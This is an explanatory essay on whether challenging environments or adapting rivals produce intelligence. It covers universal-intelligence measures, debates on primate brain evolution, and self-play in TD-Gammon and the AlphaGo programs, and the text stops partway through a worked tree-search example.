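# Do environments or other agents produce intelligence, and can AI systems make their own training environments?

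## Environments, other agents and the question between them

A learning system improves by facing demands it cannot yet meet. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where these demands come from, as do biologists who study the evolution of animal minds. They may come from a rich and varied world, through terrain, weather, mazes or mathematics, or from other learners, since a move that works against a rival can fail once the rival improves. More recently, AI developers have tried letting a system write its own tasks, and sometimes the whole world in which it practises. The disagreement matters in practice because people have to build training worlds by hand, which is slow, whereas rivals and self-made tasks mainly require computing time.

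### The basic loop

An *agent* is a system that observes, acts and can change its behaviour in response to results. Its *environment* is everything that determines what it observes and what its actions lead to. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well things are going. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this loop with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. The payout rule is part of the environment, so specifying an environment also specifies the goal.

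A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given what has happened so far. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and with fair coins it is the best one available because it is right half the time. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) adjusts those numbers by trial and error so that the policy earns more reward. If the coins nearly always land heads, an RL learner that starts by guessing one head will gradually shift to guessing two. A *curriculum* is the sequence of tasks on which a learner trains. For example, a trainer might begin with heavily biased coins and move on to coins with a bias so small that it takes many tosses to detect.

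Now suppose that a copy of the player places the coins under a cup by hand, instead of anyone tossing them, and earns the dollar whenever the guess is wrong. This is *self-play*, training in which a system's opponents or task-setters are copies or earlier versions of itself. Always guessing one head fails once the copy learns to avoid placing one head. But the players soon have nothing left to learn. Once both pick 0, 1 or 2 at random with equal chances, the guesser wins one time in three and neither side can gain by changing strategy. An opponent who adapts keeps a learner improving only if the game still has better strategies to find.

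*Transfer* is improvement on tasks that were not part of training. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with chess. If someone had changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have been useless until engineers reworked it.

### Go for one player

The board game Go neatly illustrates the case for other agents. Two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a 2019 paper from the AI company DeepMind, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues imagine the game without White. A lone player trying to surround as much of the board as possible should place black stones along the edge. Once a learner discovers this by trial and error, it has nothing more to learn from practice. When White plays too, every white stone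 is a barrier to Black's expansion, and the game on that same board has occupied millions of people for millennia.

Leibo and colleagues think that much AI research trains agents alone. Such an agent can become only as clever as its environments require, so making it cleverer means building more environments, work they compare to designing video games. They call this bottleneck the "problem problem". Their solution is to have adapting agents interact, which can generate a curriculum that nobody designed (an *autocurriculum*).

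The example proves a little less than it seems to, because many solitary tasks are richer than solitary Go. Number theory has no opponent and its axioms are fixed, yet nobody has exhausted it. Adding White also makes the task more complex and, if White learns, keeps changing it. If White followed a fixed rule and never learned, Black's problem would be far harder than the empty board, but with enough practice Black could find the best reply to that rule and would have nothing more to learn. If White studied its losses, it would change the problem again. A world without other players could have supplied the complexity, so the distinct contribution of a learning opponent is that the problem keeps changing in response to the learner.

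The question also has a conceptual problem, because an agent's environment can include other agents. For Black, White's moves are just what happens after Black's own. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accordingly treats other agents' behaviour as part of the environment's dynamics. The standard theory of RL works well as long as the other agents keep their policies fixed. It assumes a *stationary* environment, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of leading to each result. That assumption fails when the others learn. An agent's expected return can then change even though the rules of the world and the agent's own policy have not, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out formally. For example, the player who always guesses one head wins half the time against tossed coins but almost never against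 an alert copy. The learner can't average this change away like noise, because it has the structure of another agent's learning. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent among learners should train on a predicted future, because ordinary RL repeats what worked in the past and may no longer work.

Other agents are part of a learner's environment, so "environment or other agents?" is not quite a well-formed question. It makes more sense to ask whether the demand on a learner comes from a fixed world or from parts of the world that adapt to it. A frozen chess program is then part of the fixed world, while software that picks harder mazes as the learner improves is an adaptive part, though few people would call it an agent.

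Adding agents to an environment can also make it harder without making it more instructive. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, put three simple RL algorithms into small worlds of nine cells, where one moving figure left positive rewards behind it and another left negative ones. Alone, each algorithm slowly approached the score of a hand-written rule that chased the figure leaving positive rewards, a little above 0.5 on a scale where random play earns 0. When six agents shared a world and competed for the rewards, all three algorithms fell to the level of random play. They still failed to reach 0.02 in 10,000 steps after the researchers removed the two competent hand-written agents and left only a random mover beside them, so strong competition was not the cause. The algorithms kept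 a table with an entry for every situation they could perceive, and each additional agent multiplied the number of entries. Neural networks do not need such tables, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of the drop, but the distinction between added difficulty and useful challenge still holds.

### Three questions that travel together

Much of the argument about environments and agents treats three separate questions as one: what supplies new difficulty, what supplies the content the learner learns, and who writes the rules and scoring.

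In two-player Go, the opponent supplies the difficulty, while the content, such as which groups of stones survive and which shapes are weak, follows from the rules and the geometry of the grid. The opponent forces the learner to discover these facts but does not create them. People wrote the rules and the scoring long ago, and neither player can change them. A language model in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict human text, gets its content overwhelmingly from other agents, the people who wrote the text. But the text does not change in response to the model's progress, so as a source of difficulty it is a fixed environment.

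The view that intelligence comes from other agents may therefore mean quite different things. Leibo and colleagues are talking about difficulty. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make a broader case that mixes difficulty with content. They write that primate intelligence scaled with the size of social groups, "not habitat difficulty". This is a claim about what made life demanding, and they cite only a 1998 paper by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar for it. They also argue that language, writing and law let knowledge accumulate across generations without any one person having to reconstruct it, and that language models train on this accumulated knowledge. This second claim is about content, and it could be true even if Dunbar were wrong about primates.

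Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has addressed both questions at different times. A reader's comment on the blog post *an observation on self play* quotes an email, made public in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, as evidence of his early view. According to the email, agents placed together will always find "the exact level of challenge", however clever they become, and self-play yields something out of nothing. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever still found self-play attractive because it needs computing power and no data. But he called its older, competitive form too narrow, since it is good only for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills. The two positions are compatible, because an equally strong rival can keep a game challenging for as long as the game allows, while the learner still acquires only the skills the game involves.

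The question of how to set the rules and score gets less attention, perhaps because it is easy to answer for board games. A short program can count the territory at the end of a game of Go, and the players can't change its count. The question is harder when a system sets its own tasks, because a learner that controls the scoring can raise its score without learning anything.

### How a measure of intelligence takes a side

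The same disagreement turns up, rather well hidden, in the mathematics of measuring intelligence. Legg and Hutter went through definitions by psychologists and drew out a common core: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The review *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to consensus. Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula:

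$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. Each μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the *reference machine*. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

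The factor 2^(-K) is each environment's weight. Every extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter justify this particular one by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, if an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits all four numbers and continues with 58. Giving simple environments more weight likewise rewards agents that prefer simple explanations. An environment's complexity does not determine its difficulty, since even a very intricate environment is trivial if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter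 acknowledge that no program can compute K in general, so any real test has to approximate it.

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, object to how the sum weights environments. Very simple worlds dominate it, and in many simple tasks a tiny program does better than the smartest human. Other agents hardly appear in it, so they suggest that measuring intelligence this way might be like defining it for Mars. A program for a world with a competent rival normally has to describe the rival, and if that takes 100 extra bits, the world's weight shrinks by a factor of about 10^30. A short program could in principle describe a universe in which life arises by itself. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues grant that the sum includes such worlds, but they put the probability of these worlds at almost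 zero for many reference machines.

Their alternative is the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, after the two naturalists who proposed natural selection. It starts with a base world drawn by the old rule, with probability 2^(-K), and puts m agents into it, also drawn by that rule and therefore mostly very simple. All of them have the same possible actions and observations, so that only behaviour can set them apart. The agents act and collect rewards between −1 and +1. At each step an agent may die, with a probability that falls as its average reward R rises; one suggested form is δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small positive numbers. A new agent replaces each dead one. With a small constant probability c the whole world gives way to a fresh one while the agents stay, which favours adaptable agents over specialists. After i steps some agents have become likelier than others, and the new weighting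 is

$$p_i(\mu, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) = p_E(\mu) \prod_{j=1}^{m} q_i(\pi_j)$$

where p_E(μ) is the old weight of the bare world and q_i(π_j) is the probability of finding agent π_j alive after i steps of selection. The larger i is, the more demanding the company.

This definition is less practical than the formula it would replace. Neither can be computed, and this one doesn't specify the number of agents, the number of steps, the rule by which agents die or the rate at which worlds change, so it amounts to infinitely many definitions. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge these problems and propose approximating the definition with a series of tests in which agents that do well at one level populate the next.

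Averaging an agent's scores across worlds makes the choice of how to weight those worlds visible. For example, one hypothetical agent might score 0.9 in solitary worlds and 0.2 in social ones, while a second scores 0.5 and 0.7. The first ranks higher, by 0.89 to 0.50, if solitary worlds carry 99% of the weight, but the second ranks higher, by 0.66 to 0.34, if they carry 20%. The ranking therefore depends on a prior opinion about which worlds matter. A developer who trains a system on a mixture of worlds makes the same choice, since the proportions determine which skills training rewards.

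The mathematics does not settle the weights. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the score depends entirely on the reference machine. For any policy that a computer can run, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum and puts AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent, close to the minimum. Part of their construction is a machine that gives great weight to a world where any departure from the favoured policy earns nothing from then on. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues noticed a milder effect of the choice of machine. In theory, some reference machine would make Legg and Hutter's weights roughly match the Darwin-Wallace ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proves that, at least for deterministic agents and environments, no single ideal environment can replace the weighted sum.

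Hutter has since worked with Meulemans and colleagues on a revision that gives other agents a larger role. The 2007 formula places the agent outside the environment, so a program describing the environment must specify any rival in full. In the revision, the agent forms beliefs about whole universes that include itself. A program for such a universe must describe the agent anyway, so adding a second, similar agent takes few extra bits. The framework still gives shorter programs more weight, so it favors universes whose inhabitants resemble one another.

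## What the evolution of intelligence suggests

Evans and colleagues credited primate intelligence to group size and not habitat, taking one side in an old dispute among biologists about why some animals have large brains. Humans are the extreme case, with brain size tripling in the human lineage over about four million years. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy in adults and about 66% at its peak in childhood, according to *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022). Most organisms thrive with no brain at all, as the anthropologist McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, so large brains must have brought some benefit that outweighed the energy they use. Most of the research uses brain size as a rough proxy for intelligence.

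### Rivals, food and teachers

The primatologist Alison Jolly in 1966 and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey in 1976 argued that social life made primates intelligent. An animal in a group competes with its companions but also needs them as allies. One that predicts and manipulates the others slightly better leaves more offspring. Those offspring are harder to predict, so every member of the group needs more skill to keep its place. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named this idea *Machiavellian intelligence* in a 1988 book. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) give an example of this escalation in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. Lasting relationships make it worthwhile to return favours, which gives cheats an opportunity. Others then need to detect the cheats, and the cheats need to evade detection. Robin Dunbar's *social brain hypothesis* emphasises group cohesion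 more. In this account, living in large groups protects animals from predators, but keeping a large group of bonded animals together takes a large brain.

Ecological accounts explain intelligence as a way to get food. Ripe fruit is scattered and available only briefly, and the edible part is often inside a tough skin. An animal that remembers where the trees are and works out how to open the fruit gets more energy, which it can use for its offspring and its brain. In this account, an animal's getting better at solving the problem does not make the problem harder.

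The cultural account combines elements of both. Individuals learn from one another how to find and process food, a bigger brain can hold more of this knowledge, and skilled individuals leave more for the next generation to learn. Esther Herrmann and colleagues argued for a version of this in 2007 after comparing children with apes, and concluded that humans have evolved specialised skills of social cognition. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues built a mathematical model in which culture drives brain size and sociality together. If they are right, large brains and large groups can go together without either having caused the other. In the cultural account, other individuals matter mainly because one can learn from them, and the problems to be solved can still be physical, whereas in the Machiavellian account the problem is dealing with other individuals.

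### Comparing living primates

Dunbar published the best-known evidence for the social account in 1992. He compared 38 primate genera by their *neocortex ratio*, the size of the neocortex (a region involved in memory, learning and reasoning) divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Genera that live in larger groups had higher ratios, while the percentage of fruit in the diet was unrelated to the ratio. Extended to humans, the same relationship between group size and neocortex ratio predicts a natural group of about 150 people, a figure that *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* (2025) still reports.

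By the 2010s, studies of social life and brain size in primates had begun to contradict one another. DeCasien recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that one study found the largest brains in monogamous species and another found them in species that live in groups with several males and several females. The two studies had sampled different species, but both presented their results as support for the social brain hypothesis.

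DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared how well diet, group size, social system and mating system predict brain size in more than 140 species, a much larger sample than earlier studies used. They controlled for body size, because large animals have large brains, and for ancestry, because related species are not independent evidence. If ten species inherited big brains and big groups from one ancestor, a simple plot would show ten matching cases even though the two traits came together only once. With these controls, diet predicted brain size and none of the social measures did. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters, according to WGBH's *What Gave Some Primates Bigger Brains* (2017), which illustrates the result with two South American monkeys. Howler monkeys and spider monkeys both live in rainforest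 in groups of about ten, but howlers eat leaves, while spider monkeys range widely for ripe fruit and have bigger brains.

Dunbar told Smithsonian Magazine, in *What Really Made Primate Brains So Big*, that DeCasien and colleagues should have measured the neocortex instead of the whole brain, and that diet and social life are complementary explanations. A better diet may allow a species to support a bigger brain, while group living makes the bigger brain useful. He develops this idea in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), which compares 31 pairs of species. Brain size increased in species that relied on large groups, not large bodies, as their main defence against predators, and it increased substantially only in those that ate more fruit. The sample is small and comes from an old dataset, which Dunbar kept to check an earlier analysis of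 the same data. He also had to use life on the ground as a proxy for the risk of predation.

His distinction between what supplies the energy for a large brain and what selects for one is sound, and it also weakens the ecological account. Finding fruit is a mental challenge and eating it provides energy, so a correlation between fruit and brain size can't show which of the two mattered. DeCasien acknowledges that the extra energy may have helped.

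Grabowski and colleagues argue that most earlier corrections for ancestry implicitly assume that a species adapts to a new way of life at once. Their model instead lets brain size move gradually towards an optimum that depends on diet and mating system, so a species that recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have a brain the size of a fruit-eater's. Body size alone explains about 80% of the variation in brain size, so the debate is about a fairly small remainder. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of that remainder.

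The result gave some support to both the social and the dietary explanations. Among species that do not live mainly on leaves, a shift from scattered living, in which one male's range overlaps those of several females, to living in groups in which both sexes have several mates was associated with a threefold difference in relative brain size over the 73 million years of the primate family tree. Within such groups, a shift to eating mainly leaves was associated with a brain almost 50% smaller, though the standard error on that estimate was nearly as large as the estimate itself. Doubling group size predicted a brain 2.7% smaller, so group size, the measure in Dunbar's original plot, was a worse predictor than the type of society. Unlike DeCasien, Grabowski and colleagues think it more likely that leaf-eaters' brains shrank because a large gut took the energy than that fruit-eaters' brains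 grew to help them find fruit.

The choice of measure adds further uncertainty. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, concluded that studies of primate brain evolution usually produce inconsistent results. "Relative brain size" normally means how far a species lies above or below a straight line relating the logarithms of brain and body mass. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, show that this relationship is a curve, so some species may not have the unusually large or small brains for their bodies that they seemed to have, and researchers need to revisit earlier findings. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) questions the use of whole-brain size at all, because neuroscientists can now distinguish regions with different functions.

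Studies that look beyond primates have not found a single best explanation for brain size. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains*, found consistent effects of diet and some effects of sociality in primates, but in carnivores the best predictor was home range size. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the social account by comparing wild fish of the same species, which avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for octopuses, squid and their relatives, and notes that earlier research had concentrated on highly social animals similar to humans. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (2025) explains brain size by what limits the brain an animal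 can support, namely what its parents can supply and its body temperature, rather than by the problems the animal faces. On this evidence, social life probably contributed to primate brain size, but there is little support for Evans and colleagues' dismissal of habitat.

### An energy budget for the human brain

Even a perfect correlation between group size and brain size would not show which caused the other. Large groups may favour large brains, or species that evolved large brains for some other reason may then be able to live in large groups. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to address this problem by modelling how a brain grows and helps obtain the energy it needs, then testing which conditions lead to the evolution of human-sized brains in the model.

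The model follows females, whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. The brain acquires and stores skills, skills bring in energy, and the female spends that energy on maintaining and growing the three tissues. Genes control how she divides it at each age. The researchers then look for a pattern of growth that no rare mutant can beat, meaning that no other division of energy yields more offspring in a population that already follows the pattern. Four kinds of challenge stand between a female's skills and her food, and the model's central quantity is her efficiency at extracting energy from them:

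$$e = \sum_{j=1}^{4} P_j \left[ \frac{c_j}{c_j + d_j} + \varphi\, \frac{d_j}{c_j + d_j} \right]$$

P_j is the share of challenges that are of type j, d_j is their difficulty, and c_j is her competence at them, which rises with skill. The first fraction is how often she succeeds. When she fails, she relies on what her mother provides, φ, which shrinks as she gets older.

| Challenge | What sets the difficulty | Effect on brain size as its share rises | Share in the best human fit |
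|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological: one female against nature | A constant | Baseline for comparison | 60% |
| Cooperative: two females against nature | A constant | Smaller | 30% |
| Competition between individuals | The rival's skill | Larger or smaller, depending on the returns to learning | 0% |
| Competition between pairs | The rival pair's skill | Generally smaller | 10% |

The formula shows why arms races do badly in this model. An adult who no longer gets help from her mother, with a competence of 1 against a difficulty of 1, succeeds half the time. If a bigger brain triples her competence, she succeeds three-quarters of the time against a challenge from nature. A bigger-brained mutant among small-brained rivals gains as much, which is how a race can begin. But once her rivals have also tripled their competence, she is back to succeeding half the time and must feed a larger brain on the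 same energy intake. In many runs with frequent competition, brain size cycled, or it collapsed as females stopped putting energy into growth and reproduced early. Where competition between individuals did enlarge the brain, the body came out too small for a human. Cooperation shrank the brain because a female can rely on her partner's skills and save the energy her own would require.

González-Forero and Gardner ran the model for every mixture of challenges and kept the one whose adult came closest to a real woman, with a brain of about 1.3 kg and a body of about 50 kg. That mixture was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between pairs. These percentages are shares of the challenges a female faces, not of the credit for the human brain. In this model, the social challenges make the brain smaller. Ecological challenges alone produce a brain and body on the scale of a Neanderthal's,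 and Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans. Making 40% of the challenges social reduces the result to human size.

Nine of the model's parameters, including the cost of memory and how quickly a mother's help declines, had not been firmly measured. González-Forero and Gardner chose plausible values that made the model grow realistic humans when all challenges were ecological. They then held those values fixed while they varied the social shares, which favoured the ecological account. The percentages might change if someone retuned the nine values for each mixture of challenges. That was hardly practical when a single run took three to four days, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve*, report that a run now takes three to four minutes. They propose a systematic comparison of many versions of the model.

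The model also leaves out much of what the social accounts describe. All social challenges are contests or collaborations over energy between females of the same age, and none of them form lasting alliances or keep track of third parties. The risk of death is constant, so living in a group cannot protect anyone from predators, and that protection is the first step in Dunbar's argument. The results count against a particular kind of arms race over food, and much less against the social brain hypothesis as Dunbar states it.

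A third assumption, about the returns to learning, may matter most. In the model, human-sized brains evolved only with *weakly diminishing returns*, where someone who already knows a lot still gains a good deal from learning more. With *strongly diminishing returns*, where extra skill soon stops helping, the brain stayed smaller. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could keep the returns high, since a skilled individual can go on learning from what others have accumulated. But the model doesn't include culture and only offers a choice between the two return curves. McElreath therefore calls ecology the clear winner among the factors in the model and considers the link to culture speculative. If the link is real, the problems came from a fixed environment, but they continued to favor bigger brains only because people could learn the many solutions others had worked out.

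A follow-up, González-Forero (2024), *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, traced the path of evolution as well as its end point. In the model, ancestors with small brains evolved larger ones, with adult brain size rising from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg. Selection acted directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, because the model fixes survival and makes fertility depend on follicles alone. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles grant that this point is perhaps trivial in hindsight. The brain still matters in the model because it helps obtain food. Under hard ecological conditions and weakly diminishing returns, mutations that put more energy into the brain also tended to raise fertility later in life, and so they spread.

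The model only partly matches the fossil record. It reaches the right adult sizes for six human species. It also places the switch to weakly diminishing returns after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*, which agrees with stone tools suggesting that cumulative culture began in that period. The evolutionary paths to those sizes are less convincing. On the way to *Homo habilis*, brain size swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g, and *Homo heidelbergensis* gets its large brain much earlier than the fossils show.

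### Why human history says little about the odds

Even if biologists knew which pressures enlarged the human brain, they couldn't conclude from Earth's history alone that a world with the same pressures would reliably produce intelligence. Only intelligent observers can ask the question, and they all live on planets where intelligence arose. This would be true whether intelligence arises on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion, so the fact that it arose on Earth without anyone planning it isn't enough to determine which rate is right.

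In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed how this *observer selection effect* bears on the argument that engineers should be able to build what blind evolution produced. They concluded that a probabilistic version of the argument still holds, partly because abilities that evolved independently in separate lineages offer some evidence of how hard they are to evolve. But its strength depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

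The AI researcher Richard Ngo applied the point to training environments in 2020. He argued that the human ancestral environment was sufficient for general intelligence, but that people cannot tell how lucky it was. He lists many features that may have helped, including large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and a flexible voice. If only the full combination works, it will be hard to design an environment that also produces general intelligence. Ngo calls this possibility the hard paths hypothesis.

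Ngo's thought experiment separates the environment's effect on intelligence from the physical demands of a large brain. Ngo imagines giving another species as many neurons as a human has, without making its brain larger or heavier or increasing its energy needs. Its body stays the same, humans stay away, and only the organisation and content of its brain evolve for a hundred million years. Ngo then asks how many species, given the same change, would become able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. If many would, environments that lead to general intelligence are common, and the physical demands of brain tissue were the main obstacle. If few would, most environments do not favour general intelligence even without those demands.

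Ngo expects that almost every species would pick up useful narrow skills and that most would go no further. Some are too solitary to benefit from language. Others lack limbs that could use complex tools, and some would soon get so good at exploiting their prey that more intelligence wouldn't help them. Nobody can run this experiment, so this is a judgment, and he acknowledges that the selection effect applies even here. Chimpanzees share most of their history with humans, so their success in the experiment would partly reflect the same luck. More distant relatives may also share important ingredients, such as sexual selection.

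### What carries over to machines

Unlike evolution, developers can choose the environment on purpose and give a system things that evolution had to discover. Ngo gives the example of language, which is of little use to the first animal capable of it because no other animal can speak. A model trained on human text has language from the start. He thinks other ingredients would be harder to supply, such as bodies that can handle objects as flexibly as hands do.

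The percentages from the energy model do not carry over to AI. McElreath warns that they have no clear significance even for other animals, because the model aims only to explain humans. Arms races failed in the model because of the energy brain tissue requires in a growing body, and a developer's computing budget works differently. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that adding parameters has been central to improving artificial neural networks, and they take this as a further hint that larger brains brought greater abilities. They do not suggest that the pressures that enlarged the brain would improve a machine.

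Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, go furthest in drawing lessons for AI from social evolution. They think progress in AI now depends less on learning from existing data than on generating new data, and like Leibo and colleagues they look to other agents to supply it. But they don't expect arms races to be enough, because two players in direct competition eventually run out of new strategies, as in the coin-guessing game. Imitation is also limited, because a learner can copy only what somebody already does. They hope instead for *compounding innovation*, in which each new behaviour creates the opportunity for the next. In humans, they attribute it to competition, lasting relationships, social learning and language acting together, in groups that themselves compete and cooperate. This is a research proposal, and they acknowledged in 2024 that multi-agent algorithms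 still failed to achieve compounding innovation.

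## What self-play contributed in Go

Board games offer more direct evidence than primate evolution of how much an adapting opponent contributes. Researchers can train a game-playing program several times and change one thing each time, but they can't rerun evolution without the rivals. The best-known examples of self-play are the Go programs DeepMind built from 2015 onwards, but the method is older and had its first major success in backgammon.

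### TD-Gammon and its opponents

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated the likely result of a backgammon game from any position. The program scored every position it could reach with the current dice roll and moved to the best one, using the same network for both sides. The network was trained by *temporal difference learning*, the "TD" in the program's name. After each move, training shifted the estimate for the previous position towards the estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, information about who won spread back from the final positions to earlier ones.

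TD-Gammon's network started with random weights, so it played terribly at first. Two random players can take several thousand moves to finish a game of backgammon, compared with 50 or 60 for people. Yet after 200,000 games, a version that received only the number of checkers at each location played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made descriptions of the board, and the program eventually reached master level. It lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. For some opening rolls, nearly all experts had made the same risky move for 30 years, and they switched after TD-Gammon's analysis rated another move higher.

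Tesauro points out that the dice helped by pushing the players into varied positions, whereas in a game without chance, two copies of a program may settle into a narrow style that works only against each other. Earlier self-play programs for checkers and Go had run into this problem. Dice also help ensure that even a game of random moves ends, giving the program a result to learn from.

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) suspected that the evenly matched opponent mattered more than the learning method. To test this, they replaced temporal difference learning with about the simplest method available. They made a slightly altered copy of the champion network, had the two play a few games, and moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's if the copy won. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against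 Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

They then changed the opponent. The champion and its altered copy both played a third program, and the champion changed only if it lost all its games and the copy won all of its games. Against a weak fixed opponent, learning was fast at first and slowed once the learner usually won. Against a strong one, learning was very slow until the learner began to win. The best results came from using the champion as the opponent, which kept the chance of winning near 50%. Each curve averages only four runs, but the experiment directly tests what an opponent of matching strength adds.

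Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal difference learning had not been essential to TD-Gammon's success. Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) that their player was substantially weaker than his own 1992 networks. He suspected that it had learned only a linear strategy, which gives a checker on a particular point the same value regardless of the rest of the board. So even a crude learning method can get quite far with a well-matched opponent, but a better method learns more from the same kind of opponent.

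Backgammon may also be unusually forgiving. When Pollack and Blair's network played itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% as long as the two sides' checkers could still hit each other, so most moves could still affect the result. In many other tasks, an early blunder decides the outcome.

### AlphaGo began with human games

Programs played Go badly for decades. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* episode that a million-dollar prize for beating a professional expired in 2000 with nobody close to winning. The strongest program of the time had just lost to a nine-year-old who gave it nine free moves. Go has about 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so no computer can check every continuation.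 Judging who is ahead is also hard. Good players see at a glance which areas belong to whom, but programmers did not know how to express that judgment in code.

AlphaGo learned the judgment with two neural networks. A *policy network* proposed promising moves, and a *value network* estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves in 30 million positions, and then improved it through self-play. The value network learned to predict the winners of games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, a search program used both networks to look ahead.

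In 2016, Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that AlphaGo had won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. That March, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Since AlphaGo had learned from both human games and self-play, these victories could not show whether it needed the human games.

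### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

DeepMind answered that question in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random play and trained without any human games. A single network takes the board position and its recent history as input and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, v, predicts the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Neither output is useful until the network has been trained.

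Before every move the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which examines possible continuations and stores them as a branching tree. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 *simulations* per move in training. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position once, and the search averages the value into the record of every move that led there, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. At each position s along the way, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

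$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after move a in position s, and P(s,a) is the probability the network gave that move. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum under the root counts the visits to all moves b from position s. The constant c_puct sets how much the search explores. An untried move gets a large bonus if the network gave it a high probability, and the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. With enough simulations, the choice depends mainly on Q, the value found by looking ahead.

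A small invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Move A looks natural but allows a strong reply, so looking ahead along A always returns a value of −0.2. Looking ahead along B returns +0.5. Set the constant to 1 and let Q be 0 for any move the search has not tried. The first simulation follows A, the network's favourite. For the next one the scores are

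- A: −0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.1
- B: 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.3
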